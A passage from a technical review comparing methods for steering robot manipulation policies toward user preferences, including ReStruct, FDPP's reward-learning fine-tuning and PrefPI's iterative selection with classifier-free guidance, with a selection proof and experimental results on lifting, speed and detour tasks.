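The claim about other methods is correct in principle. Choosing among samples can only return actions that the policy generated, and exact guidance, as with planners, only reweights the model's distribution. *QPILOTS*, for example, reweights it using a learned estimate of future reward. But in practice, a policy's distribution includes much more than the behavior it usually shows. DynaGuide made the robot turn on the switch in 40% of trials, although the policy had trained on very few examples of this. Guidance that is too strong or inexact can also produce actions outside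 the distribution, but nothing ensures that those actions are useful.

ReStruct stays closer to the demonstrations than guidance does. If the recorded gripper speeds at some transition range from 2 to 5 centimeters per second, its controller can't output 6, while a gradient could push a diffusion policy that far. Staying close also appears important to its success. On one stacking preference, success fell from 98.4% to 14.1% when Pan and colleagues skipped the replay step, and to 26.6% when they replaced the weighted average and the range limit with a single fixed action per transition.

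Pan and colleagues limit ReStruct to behavior shown in the demonstrations and new combinations of it. In one test, the robot had learned to put each can into the bowl of the same color, then had to put cans into bowls of other colors. ReStruct succeeded, but it is unclear from the published procedure how. The replay step keeps only complete demonstrations that satisfy the request, and no demonstration would satisfy a new pairing of can and bowl.

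The experiments also don't show that guidance can't handle such requests. The only guided diffusion policy in the comparison used a penalty term, and it averaged 33.8% in simulation. Pan and colleagues didn't test DynaGuide or VLS, and VLS can also divide a request into ordered stages. The more useful distinction is that DynaGuide and VLS can shift individual actions, while ReStruct mainly rearranges the steps of a task. None of the three adds a skill to the policy.

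### Retraining on human preferences

Further training can in principle teach a policy behavior that it rarely or never showed before. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) first learns a reward from human comparisons, then fine-tunes the policy with reinforcement learning. For each preference, a reward network is trained with the Bradley-Terry model on 1,024 labeled pairs of single moments from the policy's runs. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the policy close to its original version so that it doesn't forget the task.

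In two simulated block-stacking tests, fine-tuning reduced the final horizontal distance between the blocks' centers from 3.91 to 0.94 centimeters in the first and their final misalignment from 33 to 21 degrees in the second. Success rose from 88% to 92% and 96%, respectively, probably because neatly placed blocks are less likely to fall. In the third test, a simulated tool had to push a block into place without entering a forbidden area. Success fell from 98% to 90%, and the average run became twice as long because the tool had to take a detour.

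The published table for that third test gives 0% before fine-tuning and 100% after it, which are presumably the shares of runs that avoided the forbidden area. The text describes them as the shares that entered it, but the plots show the fine-tuned policy avoiding it.

FDPP learns its reward from single moments, so the reward can't directly measure how long a task takes or how smooth a movement is. The reward also stays near zero in states the original policy never visited, so it doesn't steer the policy toward behavior a user wants there.

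### Moving the policy step by step

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, address requests for behavior that the policy practically never shows. They define the effective support of a policy as the set of trajectories with a probability density of at least some small threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\{\tau\mid p(\tau)\ge\epsilon\}$$

A behavior outside this set will probably not appear in the first batch of runs, so no one can select it. But people can select the runs that come closest, and the policy can move toward them and try again. Each round works as follows:

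1. Run the current policy $N$ times.
2. Have the user select the $m$ runs they like best.
3. Fine-tune the policy on the selected runs with a "preferred" mark in the input, and on all successful runs so far without the mark.
4. Use classifier-free guidance to exaggerate the difference between the marked and unmarked predictions. The guided policy produces the runs for the next round.

In their experiments with PI0.5, Rho and colleagues used a guidance weight of $\omega=5$, twice AlignDiff's. PI0.5 uses flow matching, so the guidance acts on predicted velocities instead of predicted noise.

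The theory assumes that the user ranks runs by some hidden utility $U$. Let $F(u)$ be the share of the current policy's runs with a utility of at most $u$. A run with utility $u$ gets selected if at most $m-1$ of the others are better, which has the probability

$$g(u)=\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\binom{N-1}{j}\,[1-F(u)]^{j}\,F(u)^{N-1-j}$$

This probability never falls as $u$ rises, so selection preserves the user's ranking even though the method never learns the utility itself. If $p(\tau)$ is the distribution of the current policy's runs, the selected runs have a distribution proportional to $p(\tau)\,g(U(\tau))$. Guidance with weight $\omega$ then aims for

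$$p_\omega(\tau)\propto p(\tau)\,g(U(\tau))^{\omega}$$

Differentiating the average utility of this distribution with respect to $\omega$ gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\omega}\,\mathbb{E}\left[U\right]=\text{Cov}\left[U,\;\log g(U)\right]\ge0$$

The covariance can't be negative because $\log g$ never falls when $U$ rises. So in theory, stronger guidance never lowers the average utility, and any positive weight does at least as well as the current policy.

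### What the proof leaves open

A higher average doesn't by itself mean new behavior. Suppose a robot lifts an object to heights spread evenly between 10 and 20 centimeters, and the user picks the higher of two runs. With $\omega=5$, the average height rises from 15 to 18.6 centimeters, but the maximum is still 20.

Repeated rounds can still make very rare behavior common. If the user selects the top 40% of runs, selection makes a run at most 2.5 times as probable, and a weight of 5 raises that limit to $2.5^5\approx98$ times. A behavior that occurs once in a million runs could occur about once in 10,000 after one round and once in 100 after two. But if the policy can't produce a behavior at all, in theory these rounds can't make it appear, so it has to come from the network generalizing beyond the runs it trains on.

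Rho and colleagues note that their proof compares the selected runs with those of the current policy, whereas their algorithm trains the unmarked predictions on successful runs from all rounds. This preserves variety, but it can also make guidance shift behavior further. Suppose heights follow bell curves of equal width, with an average of 15 centimeters for the current policy, 15.5 for the selected runs and 14.5 for all earlier runs. Guidance relative to the current policy gives an average of $15+5\times0.5=17.5$ centimeters, while guidance relative to all earlier runs gives $14.5+5\times1=19.5$.

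The proof applies guidance to complete trajectories, while the policy applies it to one short action sequence at a time, and combining many such steps need not give the same result. The PI0.5 experiments also differ from the proof in selecting only from successful runs and in marking up to 40 selected runs from recent rounds in the training data, not just the latest batch. The proof doesn't cover errors from training on so few runs. It therefore explains why the method should shift behavior in the right direction but doesn't guarantee improvement in practice.

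### How far the behavior moved

On a real arm, the robot's maximum lifting height rose from 10.7 to 19.8 centimeters after three rounds of 50 runs. Three more rounds raised it only to 20.4. In another test, the time to pick up a cube and place it on a plate fell from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds after five rounds of 30 runs. In a third, the robot learned to throw the cube 4.5 times as far. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds.

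In simulation, PI0.5 became 25% to 38% faster at three tasks within 400 runs. It lifted a bowl 65% higher within 320 runs and pushed a plate 106% farther in the preferred direction within 200. The paper's introduction gives larger changes, including an increase in height from about 15 to 37 centimeters, and doesn't explain the difference. Plots of the paths before and after training hardly overlap. About half of the change came in the early rounds, when success was mostly above 90%. Changes beyond that reduced success by 20% to 30%. *Spectral Steering* (2026), which presents another steering method, likewise cautions that following a request more closely doesn't guarantee success at the task.

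Rho and colleagues also compared PrefPI with FDPP and three other methods on smaller diffusion policies, giving each method the same number of human labels. Of the five methods, PrefPI changed the behavior most when the goal was to finish sooner or to put a can down farther away. FDPP did not make the policies meaningfully faster. But when the goal was a wider detour while approaching an object, FDPP produced a larger detour and succeeded more often, while PrefPI's success rate fell to about 30%. FDPP used about twice as many runs in total because its reinforcement learning needs additional runs without labels.

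The policy in the detour test varied very little between runs. Over 250 runs, its average detour was 1.90 centimeters with a standard deviation of 0.022, so the user's favorite runs differed from the others by fractions of a millimeter. To test whether this lack of variety matters, Rho and colleagues trained two versions of PI0.5 on 100 artificial demonstrations each, with lifting heights centered on 15 centimeters.

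| Heights in the demonstrations | Height after PrefPI | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 to 17.5 cm | about 24 cm | above 85% |
| 14 to 16 cm | about 20 cm | about 50% |

Both versions went well beyond the demonstrated range, but the one trained on more varied demonstrations went further and failed less often. Varied demonstrations therefore help even when none of them satisfies the request.

A measured quantity, such as the bowl's height, determined the ranking in the simulated detour tests. This made the user's choices perfectly consistent, so the results don't show whether PrefPI would work as well for humanness, which people disagree about.

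### What a request beyond the recordings costs

Adapting a frozen policy to a new request takes some computation and perhaps a few pictures or a sentence, but a request for behavior absent from the training data requires time on the robot. PrefPI's speed test on the real arm took 150 runs, which lasted about 20 seconds each at first and 11 at the end, or roughly 27 to 50 minutes of movement in total, not counting the time to reset the cube. Someone had to rank the runs, and the policy trained again after every round, with 3,000 updates each time in the standard settings. Before the test, PI0.5 needed 100 demonstrations because it couldn't do the task at all.

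Reduced reliability is the less predictable drawback. The robot has to try behavior for which it has no recordings, and the success rate fell slightly in some tests and to about 30% in another. On a real robot, some of those failures could cause damage. Stopping after a few rounds limits the loss of reliability but also limits how much the behavior changes.

The user also gets a policy that has moved in one direction, with no scale for adjusting how far. Someone who wants a lifting height of exactly 15 centimeters would have to use a policy from an earlier round or rank runs by how close they come to 15. AlignDiff has such a scale, but it ends at the strongest behavior in the dataset. Extending it would require recordings of stronger behavior, which a method like PrefPI could supply. The planner would then need new attribute labels and more training.
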